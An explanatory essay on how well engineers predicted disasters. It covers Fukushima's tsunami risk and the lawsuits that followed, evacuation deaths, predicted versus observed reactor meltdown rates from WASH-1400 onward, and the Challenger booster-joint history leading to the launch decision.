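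The plant needed nearly all of this margin. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, so the wave peaked less than a metre below the site. One of the plant's five power lines kept working. Seawater still got into a basement at Unit 2 and disabled two of that reactor's three diesel generators.

Farther south, a modest improvement to the wall around its seawater pumps protected the Tokai plant. The operator was raising the wall because the prefecture had published a higher tsunami estimate. Water entered through an unfinished section and stopped one pump, but the other two kept cooling the diesel generators.

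### Whether TEPCO could have foreseen it

In 2012 a commission of the Japanese parliament, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami that rose above the plant's ground level could cut all its power. It also found that the regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, had repeatedly given way to the companies it supervised.

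The IAEA put more weight on a belief, shared by operators, regulators and government, that Japanese plants were too safe for such an accident. This is a milder criticism than collusion, though both could be true. The commission thought the earthquake might have damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had significantly damaged safety equipment at any of the reactors.

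Japanese courts have reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen ($97 billion) in a suit brought by 48 shareholders (Fortune, 2022). AP reported that the court found the executives had known of the danger but failed to take the utmost precautions. The shareholders had argued that the company could have put emergency power on higher ground, while the executives said the risk was unpredictable (AFP, *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned*, 2025).

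In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the order. It held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, despite the 2002 assessment, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the judges did not regard the long-term forecasts as "pressing data" that required immediate action. The shareholders said they would appeal. In a separate criminal case, a court acquitted three former executives in 2019. A higher court upheld the acquittals, and The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* notes that this ruling was at odds with the 2022 order. The Supreme Court made the acquittals final in March 2025.

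Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. By nuclear standards, this flood was not extremely unlikely. The 2002 assessment's 6% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. According to Sornette and colleagues, the risk assessments that licensing authorities accept usually put the chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. An engineer who gave the 2002 assessment only one chance in ten of being right would still have had to assume about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a flood each year, which is too high if the flood also melts the core. That was enough to justify protecting the generators, though a court may reasonably want firmer evidence before it convicts or bankrupts someone.

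Evacuees have also sued the state. In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected their claims because the tsunami was so much larger than predicted that a seawall built to the prediction would probably have failed. Lower courts have followed that ruling. On 2 September 2026 an Osaka court cleared the state but ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 evacuees who had sought 2.9 billion yen (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026). On 28 October a Tokyo court also cleared the state and ordered TEPCO to pay 212 plaintiffs about 63 million yen, or roughly 300,000 yen each (Caixin, *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手*, 2026). Other evacuees had settled with the company that August (The Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026). These payments are not evidence that TEPCO could have foreseen the wave, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay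 for accident damage whether or not it was at fault.

### The radiation and the evacuation

Nobody died of acute radiation sickness. UNSCEAR estimated that adults from the evacuated towns received average doses of less than 6 millisieverts in the first year, about what natural sources give in two or three years. It does not expect a detectable rise in cancer among the public. Some 25,000 people worked at the plant in the first year and a half, and their average dose was about 12 millisieverts, with a maximum of 679. Of the 174 workers who received more than 100 millisieverts, UNSCEAR expected two or three to develop cancer because of the radiation, compared with about 70 who would develop cancer anyway. In 2018 the government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer, though under compensation rules that do not require scientific proof.

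Doctors have screened about 300,000 children and teenagers with ultrasound and found more than 200 thyroid cancers. Some researchers blame radiation, but UNSCEAR attributes the number to the screening, which finds small tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed for years. Thyroid doses were far lower than at Chernobyl, and the cancers did not cluster in the youngest children as they did there.

The evacuation did much more measurable harm than the radiation. More than 100,000 people left because of the radiation, as the government widened the evacuation zone from 3 km to 20 km in less than a day. At a hospital and nursing home near the plant, more than 40 patients died during or soon after a chaotic evacuation that kept some of them on buses for hours. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found that in five nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma, the death rate after evacuation was 2.7 times the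 earlier rate. The rate differed a good deal between homes, which suggests that how people were moved mattered as well as the move itself.

Officials in Fukushima Prefecture attribute about 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, from causes such as interrupted medical care and the strain of displacement. This figure includes people made homeless by the tsunami alone. But Miyagi, the prefecture to the north, recorded only about 930 such deaths, even though the tsunami killed several times as many people there as in Fukushima. Most of the 2,300 deaths therefore probably resulted from the nuclear accident and the response to it.

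Staying put would also have carried a risk. UNSCEAR estimated that evacuation spared adults up to about 50 millisieverts. If all 100,000 evacuees had avoided that much, the total would have been 5,000 person-sieverts. At a 5 to 10% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the evacuation would have prevented 250 to 500 deaths. The true figure is probably much lower, because most people would have received a smaller dose. Even with these generous assumptions, the evacuation seems to have killed several times as many people as it saved.

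The first orders may still have been right, because on 12 March nobody could say how much radiation would escape. Later that month, a government adviser's worst-case scenario included evacuations as far away as Tokyo. There is a much stronger case against moving frail patients at once, without doctors or anywhere to take them, and against keeping whole towns closed for years, when officials could measure the doses. Some 22,600 people were still displaced in May 2026, according to Caixin. Any count of the accident's harm should also include the evacuation deaths, since nobody would have ordered the evacuation if the reactors had stayed cool.

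### What regulators changed

In September 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Its rules, in force since 2013, require operators to reassess natural hazards as knowledge improves, which no rule required before the accident. Older plants must meet new standards before they can run. Operators must also prevent any single event from disabling all the safety systems, and prepare for core damage in case prevention fails. A reactor at the Onagawa plant restarted in 2024 behind a new seawall 29 metres high.

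Other countries ran "stress tests" of their plants against extreme earthquakes and floods, and added backup power and water. American regulators required portable pumps and generators that staff can connect when the installed ones fail. This equipment is useful because nobody needs to have predicted the cause of the blackout. But seismic limits still depend on data that operators supply. In September 2026 two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned in a scandal over tampering with earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026).

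## How often reactors fail, predicted and observed

American officials predicted how often reactor cores would melt long before there were enough accidents to check the predictions. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, made the first estimate in 1957 by asking experts how likely a reactor was to lose its cooling water and have both its emergency cooling and its containment fail. Their guesses came to about one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, though the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In 1971 the commission's staff put the chance of major core damage at one in 100 million.

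The next year the commission asked Norman Rasmussen's team to replace the guesses with a calculation. About 60 people spent three years on the Reactor Safety Study, which engineers usually call WASH-1400. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. Its historian, Tom Wellock, writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that officials had wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

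The team analyzed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It used fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system in an event tree would fail. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as no water reaching the core, and works backwards through the possible causes and their probabilities. The team could therefore use records of pump failures, valve failures and human mistakes to estimate how often a whole system would fail, even if none ever had.

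The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors the team expected in the United States by about 1980. Most melts would probably kill nobody. About one in five would force people to leave an area of 20 square miles or more. The worst accident in the study had a one in a billion chance per reactor-year and would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards.

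The team's summary compared these odds with those of other disasters. It estimated that 100 reactors together were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people, roughly once in a million years. The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. By the team's figures, an accident with odds of one in a million per reactor-year would also cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total.

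The team thought it significant that American reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record was compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one melt every 67 reactor-years, so it was too short to test a prediction of one every 20,000 reactor-years.

### Criticism and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain that the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of about five in either direction, was too small.

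The panel found that Rasmussen's team had made accidents look too rare by dealing poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems, and too common by giving operators no credit for improvising. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrated both problems. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to a mass of cables, and equipment failed all over the plant, but the operators managed to keep the core under water. The study had treated fires and earthquakes as negligible, but the panel was not convinced. The study had also dismissed tsunamis because designers had to build coastal plants to withstand the largest waves they could expect.

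Frank von Hippel, a member of the panel, doubted more fundamentally that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by operating experience. In 1978 that limit was still very loose.

The utilities' research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), thought the study was probably too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the study's results could be too optimistic by at most a factor of four. A later paper in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400* (1981), used the operating record of the world's water-cooled reactors, including the US Navy's, to argue that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. The record was too short for such a firm conclusion, because even 3,000 reactor-years without a melt would be compatible with a rate of one melt per 1,000 reactor-years.

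In January 1979 the NRC accepted the panel's findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. Wellock reports that the decision discouraged NRC staff from using risk assessment at all.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted. Maintenance workers had accidentally stopped the pumps that fed water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor's cooling water. The reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, because the light responded to the signal sent to the valve rather than to the valve's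 position. Steam in the reactor also pushed up the water level in the tank where the operators measured it, so they thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment held, and little radioactivity escaped. Similar valves had stuck open at other plants, but nobody had warned the operators.

The accident combined a small leak, a routine disturbance and human error. Rasmussen's team had found that such events mattered more than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had worried about most. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not properly reflect this finding.

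The accident suggests that the study's core-melt figure was too low, although a single accident is weak evidence. American commercial reactors had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years by then. If melts happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one so soon was about 2%. At once in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's range, it was about 10%. The study's ranking of causes was more useful, and official inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment. According to the NRC historian, the method could now "simply focus on making reactors safer" instead of proving that they were already safe.

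### The observed rate

Sornette and colleagues counted 3 to 5 core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The events were at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The total is three if Fukushima counts as one event, and five if each reactor that melted there counts separately.

The world's reactors have now accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. In July 2026 the IAEA (2026) listed 417 running reactors with a combined age of about 13,900 years, and closed reactors add several thousand more. We can also estimate the total by starting with the roughly 14,000 reactor-years accumulated by the time of Fukushima and adding the over 6,000 that slightly more than 400 reactors have accumulated since.

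| What counts as a failure | Number | Observed rate: one per | 95% confidence interval: one per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large release of radioactivity (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 10,000 reactor-years | 2,800 to 83,000 |
| Core damage, Fukushima counted once | 3 | 6,700 | 2,300 to 32,000 |
| Core damage, Fukushima counted three times | 5 | 4,000 | 1,700 to 12,000 |
| The same, plus partial melts in other commercial reactors | 12 | 1,700 | 950 to 3,200 |

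The last row adds three reactors at Fukushima to the nine earlier partial melts that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque cited. Two experimental reactors in Idaho, SL-1 and EBR-I (which partly melted in 1955), would bring the total to 14, but including them would also require counting the operating years of other experimental reactors. The intervals assume that failures are independent, which the three at Fukushima clearly were not, so the intervals in the last two rows are too narrow.

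Regulators usually accept core-damage rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 reactor-years. Over 20,000 reactor-years, the higher rate implies an average of two core-damage accidents, and three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time. The lower rate implies an average of 0.2, and three or more would happen about once in 900 times. The WASH-1400 figure implies an average of one, with about an 8% chance of three or more. The record is therefore compatible with the most pessimistic of the usual predictions and almost rules out the most optimistic as an average for the whole fleet.

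Predictions of large releases look worse. Sornette and colleagues put the usual range at one per 100,000 to one per million reactor-years. Even at the higher rate, only 0.2 releases would be expected so far, and the chance of two or more would be less than 2%. Leaving out Chernobyl, because it lacked a Western containment and the study's method was never applied to it before the accident, makes the record unsurprising, since the chance of at least one release would be about 18%. But almost every accident has some feature that would justify excluding it afterwards, and an analyst who accepts every such reason will always conclude that the remaining reactors are safe.

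Specialists in risk assessment reply that most of their calculations were never meant to cover every cause of an accident. Many include only faults that begin inside the plant during normal operation. The specialists say the method is sound and people have misread the results. That is a fair defence of the engineers, but it also means that the published figures do not give the full chance of a reactor meltdown.

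Core-damage accidents are too rare to show, on their own, whether the average of one per 6,700 reactor-years still applies. Around 400 reactors have run for the 40 years since Chernobyl, or about 16,000 reactor-years, with one core-damage accident. The 4,000 or so reactor-years up to and including Chernobyl had two. The rate seems to have fallen to an eighth of what it was, but even if the risk had never changed, there would be about a 10% chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in the first fifth of the record.

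### Counting smaller accidents

Smaller accidents provide more data. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, searched English-language news and official reports for accidents at power stations, mines and fuel plants that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They found 174 from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, counting clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and $6 million for each death. They based their main analysis on the roughly 100 that cost $20 million or more, because small accidents often go unreported.

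The number of these accidents per operating reactor fell steeply from the 1970s and dropped again after Chernobyl. Wheatley and colleagues found no significant decline since then. They recommended an estimate of 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per plant per year for 2014, or about one a year worldwide. Most are much milder than a core melt. Because they are about 17 times as common as melts, the fall in their frequency is much better established than any fall in the frequency of melts.

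The median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the distribution after 1980 has a very heavy tail. Above $20 million, the chance that an accident costs more than x is roughly proportional to x^(−0.55), so accidents costing ten times as much are only about 3.5 times as rare. Each tenfold range of costs therefore adds nearly three times as much to the average loss as the range below it, and the average has no limit unless something caps the damage. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events.

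Estimates of future losses therefore depend heavily on accidents larger than any so far. If Fukushima were the worst possible accident, the world's reactors would lose about $1.5 billion a year on average. If the worst were ten times as costly, the average would be $5.5 billion. Wheatley and colleagues also put the chance of another loss as large as Fukushima's at 50% within 50 years, using the upper end of their accident rate and an even heavier tail for the largest losses. With the lower end of the rate and the simpler formula above, the chance reaches 50% in about 130 years. They acknowledged "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

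By this measure, WASH-1400 was less accurate about the size of accidents than about their frequency. The costliest accident it predicted would cost $14 billion (about $60 billion in 2013 money), again with a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that Fukushima cost about $166 billion. WASH-1400 left out the plant itself and the cost of replacing its electricity, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

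### Fewer accidents with a heavier tail

Suppose a fleet of reactors has 100 small accidents and one disaster in a given period. Engineers then add defences that prevent 90 of the small accidents but not the disaster, because a single flood or design flaw would defeat all the defences at once. The total falls from 101 to 11, and the disaster's share rises from 1% to 9%. The reactors are no more dangerous than before, but the distribution of the remaining accidents has a much heavier tail.

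Sornette and colleagues suggest a second mechanism, in which accidents grow in steps. At each step, there is some chance that the accident gets past another safety barrier and multiplies the damage. If that chance is one in five and each step makes the damage ten times as great, then losses ten times as large are five times as rare. This is close to the pattern they found in an earlier set of 99 accidents. Preventing accidents from starting reduces the number of every size, but the proportion of large ones falls only if engineers also make accidents less likely to spread. In their data, the number of accidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, while the proportions of large and small ones hardly changed. They concluded that the industry had become better at preventing accidents but not at limiting them.

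Wheatley and colleagues go further and argue that extreme accidents became more frequent after 1980 even as moderate ones declined. The evidence for this is weaker. The smaller dataset showed no significant difference in the distribution of losses before and after Three Mile Island. The larger one did, but the test is most sensitive to changes near the middle of a distribution, so the result may partly reflect a fall in the median. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that better reporting of small accidents after 1979 could explain part of that fall. Reactors had also run for only about 2,000 reactor-years before 1980. At a rate of one large release per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number in that time is only 0.2, so the absence of any is weak evidence that early reactors were less prone to disaster.

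The "dragon kings" in the paper's title are accidents too large to fit the pattern of the smaller ones. Four releases of radioactivity form a cluster well above the rest: Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. This could mean that accidents escalate uncontrollably once they pass a certain size. But the analysis has only 15 data points, and Kyshtym was not a reactor accident. Sornette and colleagues themselves left Three Mile Island out of their count of large releases because so little radioactive iodine escaped.

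### Objections to the figures

Some nuclear experts object that such statistics pool reactors that have little in common. They argue that Chernobyl's control rods are no guide to a modern water-cooled reactor, and that engineers have changed the surviving plants after every major accident. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same difficulty with companies and drivers who learn from experience, and still find stable patterns. Their analysis also lets the accident rate change over time. This works fairly well for the common accidents, but there have been only three core melts, too few to estimate a separate rate for each design, so for these one has to choose between an average over unlike reactors and no observed rate.

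The cost data also have gaps, because a search in English will miss some accidents in non-English-speaking countries and the Soviet Union concealed many of its own. Costs also depend on where an accident happens and how a government responds. Chernobyl released far more radioactivity than Fukushima, but its cost in the dataset is only about a fifth as high. The International Nuclear Event Scale, which officials use to grade accidents from 1 to 7, is hard to use instead because only about 40% of the events in the dataset have a grade.

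Other critics doubt the calculated frequency of core damage itself. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, start from how analysts calculate it, which is by multiplying the rate of initiating events, such as a loss of power, by the fraction of the time when the plant's protections would not work. The calculation is correct only if initiating events are no more likely at those times than at others.

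Suppose a plant loses power once in ten years on average and its backup pumps are out of service 0.1% of the time. The usual calculation multiplies the two, which gives a core damage rate of 0.1 × 0.001 per year, or once in 10,000 years. If the maintenance that takes the pumps out of service also makes a power failure five times as likely, the true rate is about once in 2,000 years. Wortman and colleagues conclude that the usual calculation is biased towards optimism and that regulators should not rely on it. The calculation could also overestimate the risk. If an operator never services pumps when a storm is coming, a power failure is less likely to coincide with a pump outage than the calculation assumes. Operating records seldom contain enough data to show which effect is larger.

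The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how wrong a risk estimate can be. In 2001 the NRC wanted the operator to check for cracks around the control rods on top of the reactor vessel. The operator used a risk assessment to argue for a delay, and the NRC accepted one based on an estimate that it would raise the chance of core damage by about 1 in 200,000. When workers inspected the vessel in 2002, they found that leaking, acidic water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through its steel lid. A stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding in the reactor's pressure. The first estimate had not accounted for such a hole, and the NRC later calculated that the chance of core damage while it existed had been about 1 in 170.

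### Deaths per unit of electricity

Comparing the danger of nuclear power with that of other ways of making electricity requires deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), not just a reliable accident rate. If the average reactor has generated about 5 TWh a year, the world's reactors have produced some 100,000 TWh. The 5 TWh figure is lower than today's average because early reactors were smaller. The table combines the different death tolls for Chernobyl with the about 2,300 deaths that officials attribute to the aftermath of the Fukushima disaster.

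| Deaths from Chernobyl | Deaths per TWh, including Fukushima |
|---|---|
| About 45 (those established by 2005) | 0.02 |
| 9,000 (UN agencies' projections) | 0.1 |
| 16,000 (projection for most of Europe) | 0.2 |
| 60,000 (highest estimate by critics of the UN figures) | 0.6 |
| 985,000 (Yablokov and colleagues) | 10 |

These figures leave out uranium miners and ordinary accidents at work. For comparison, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal plants in Europe caused about 25 deaths per TWh and gas plants about 3, nearly all through air pollution. Both estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of four.

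A heavy-tailed risk can look safer than it is, because the worst accident may not have happened yet. But nuclear accidents would have had to kill about 2.5 million people to match coal's death rate, far more than even Yablokov's disputed total. Matching gas would take about 300,000 deaths, five times the highest estimate from critics who used standard risk factors. Nuclear power would therefore remain safer than coal under almost any plausible error in the accident statistics, while its advantage over gas depends somewhat more on rejecting Yablokov's method, which there are good reasons to reject.

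### The cost of caution

If nuclear power is much safer than coal, rules that stop people from building or running reactors can lead to more deaths. Reactors generated 2,703 TWh in 2025, according to *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green 2026), by Jim Green, a critic of the industry. At 25 deaths per TWh, generating the same electricity from coal would have killed nearly 70,000 people.

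Two groups of economists have estimated how many deaths resulted from shutting reactors down. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima had led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because fossil-fuel plants replaced much of the lost power. In the same year Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied Japan, where electricity prices rose after the reactors stopped and people heated their homes less. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths from cold in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. Both results depend on estimates of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running, but neither requires an unusual assumption about radiation.

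The case is harder to make for reactors that were never built. American utilities cancelled more than 100 orders in the 1970s and early 1980s. Regulators did add to the cost, and by 1976 they had required 64 changes to a single reactor. But about 40% of the cancellations came before Three Mile Island, and in a government survey, utility executives named regulation as a factor in only 38 of 100 cancellations. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made any large plant expensive. When a utility cancelled a reactor because the power wasn't needed, it didn't build a coal plant instead.

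Defenders of strict rules also point out that nuclear power's death rate is low partly because of those rules. The strong containment at Three Mile Island was expensive, but without it the accident could have been far worse. Safety and output can also improve together. From the 1980s, American regulators and utilities used risk assessment to identify the equipment that mattered most and maintain it better. Emergency shutdowns fell by about three-quarters, and the average plant's output rose from 55% of its maximum to nearly 90%.

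Whether one more precaution is worthwhile depends on what generates the electricity while the reactor is delayed. Suppose a new rule delays a reactor that would produce 10 TWh a year by one year. If coal fills the gap, the delay causes about 250 deaths. At one large release per 10,000 reactor-years, the reactor has a 0.4% chance of a large release over 40 years. If a release kills 10,000 people, a rule that removed the risk entirely would prevent 40 deaths on average, about a sixth of the number caused by the delay. If gas fills the gap, the delay would cause about 30 deaths, slightly fewer than such a rule would prevent. With wind or solar power, it would cause very few. The calculation leaves out abandoned towns and the money lost in an accident, both of which favour the rule.

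## Challenger

Reactor accidents are so rare that checking the official predictions of their frequency took decades. Managers at NASA, the American space agency, put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. Former secretary of state William Rogers led the inquiry. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the accident to a leaking joint in one of the two booster rockets. Engineers had been arguing about the joint's design for more than eight years.

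### How the joint worked

The shuttle took off attached to a large tank of liquid fuel, with a solid-fuel booster on either side. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made each booster in four steel segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. The bottom rim of each segment fitted into a U-shaped slot in the top of the one below. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, sealed the joint. They lay in grooves in the wall of the slot and ran round the booster. Each booster had three of these "field joints", so every flight had six. Similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle.

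Putty inside the joint shielded the two rubber O-rings from burning gas. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the putty outwards, compressing the air in front of it and forcing the primary O-ring tightly into the gap between the segments. The secondary O-ring was a backup.

In 1977 Thiokol filled a test case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the two rims of the joint bent apart, although the designers had calculated that pressure would close it. During a launch, the gap between them would widen by up to 0.7 mm at the primary ring and 0.4 mm at the backup. It would widen fastest after 0.2 to 0.3 seconds and stop after about 0.6 seconds, so the primary ring needed to seal within about the first 0.2 seconds.

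A squeezed O-ring can keep a widening gap sealed by springing back to its round shape, but cold rubber springs back slowly. At 30°F (−1°C), a ring is only a fifth as responsive as at 75°F (24°C). Gas pressure can push the ring into place instead, if gas can get behind it. In the joint that failed, the gap before launch averaged about 0.1 mm, so the flattened ring probably filled its groove and left no room for gas behind it.

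In small-scale tests after the accident, rings in a joint this tight did not seal at 25°F (−4°C) and sealed consistently without leaking only at 55°F (13°C). With a gap five times as wide, most sealed even at 25°F. Cold was therefore dangerous mainly when the fit was tight. Other joints that morning were probably about as cold and as tight, but only one joint visibly leaked.

The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), and the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F (−2°C). Cameras recorded puffs of smoke from the joint between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds after ignition. The leak may then have stopped for almost a minute because debris from the burning fuel plugged the gap. A flame appeared at 58 seconds and soon burned into the fuel tank.

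### How damage became acceptable

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters. After the 1977 test, Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more warnings, which his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol's engineers did not believe the joint's opening would cause serious trouble, and the design stayed the same.

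| Date | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas eats 1.3 mm into a primary ring | Nobody raises it at the reviews before the next flight |
| December 1982 | Marshall's managers accept that the backup ring may not seal once the joint has opened | NASA reclassifies the joint as having no backup, then waives its rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Gas erodes two primary rings on the tenth flight | Thiokol calculates that erosion cannot exceed 2.3 mm and cites a test in which a ring sealed with 2.4 mm missing |
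| January 1985 | On the coldest flight yet, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), soot passes the primary ring in two field joints | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never seals and loses 4.3 mm, and the backup is damaged too | Marshall makes the problem a formal bar to launching, then waives the bar for six flights in a row |

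The 2.3 mm limit left a margin of only 5%, and it applied only if the ring had already sealed when the gas reached it. The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the limit. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. Mulloy replied that his team had found the cause. Crews checked each joint by pumping air between the two rings, but at the pressure they had used, putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. They had since raised the pressure.

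This solution made another problem worse. The air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could then shoot through them onto the rubber. Rings in the nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights after tests at the lowest pressure and on 88% after tests at the highest. Thiokol and NASA knew this but accepted it, because they wanted to be sure each ring could seal.

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, objected to the idea that the rings had a safety margin. NASA managers had argued that if gas burned a third of the way through a ring, the ring had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a truck cracks a beam a third of the way through. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the bridge has no safety factor, even if it stays up.

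NASA's written case for flying without a backup also relied on the Air Force's Titan rocket, whose joints had only one O-ring. In March 1984 George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, noted that Titans had flown with more than 1,000 such joints and none had failed. But he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. Titan's insulation fitted together so tightly that it often held back the pressure by itself, while the shuttle had only putty in front of its rings. Titan's record was therefore a poor guide to the shuttle's. Even if the joints had been equally reliable, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to 0.3% per joint after 1,000 successes, or nearly 2% for a flight with six joints.

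By the summer of 1985 some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, warned the company's head of engineering in July that a field joint could fail in the same way as the nozzle joint and kill the crew. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good backup seal was "most critical", but that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol also set up a task force to find a new design. Its members complained that autumn that the rest of the company was obstructing them, and one began a report with the word "HELP!"

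### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida would be only about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. In a first call that evening, they suggested waiting until noon or later. At 8:45 p.m. a larger group joined a telephone conference between Utah, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Thiokol had faxed its charts from Utah to the other two sites.

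Boisjoly explained that cold would slow the primary ring, so gas might get past it too late for the backup ring to seal. Thiokol expected the backup to work if the primary failed in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, but it was less likely to work after that, and very unlikely to after 0.33 seconds. In bench tests in 1985, a squeezed ring kept contact with separating metal plates at 100°F (38°C) but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F (24°C). At 50°F (10°C), it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

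Boisjoly had also inspected the boosters from the cold flight of January 1985. Soot had turned the grease between the rings jet black, and in one joint the blackened grease extended along almost a third of the circumference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

NASA's managers challenged this. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a primary ring in October 1985, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that there had been much more soot on the cold flight, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for relying on the primary ring. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy also complained that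 Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet the new one. He later said he thought only the people with him in Florida had heard this complaint.

NASA had some evidence that the rings could seal in the cold. They had sealed in two tests with cold gas at 30°F, and the field joints of a test motor had come through a firing at 40°F (4°C) undamaged. But the gas tests did not use a real joint, and workers smoothed out the putty before firing test motors but not before flights.

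Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to confer, but the group in Utah left the line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over their evidence again, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that a ring could still seal after losing about three times as much rubber as any field joint had lost so far, and that the backup ring would be in position if the first failed.

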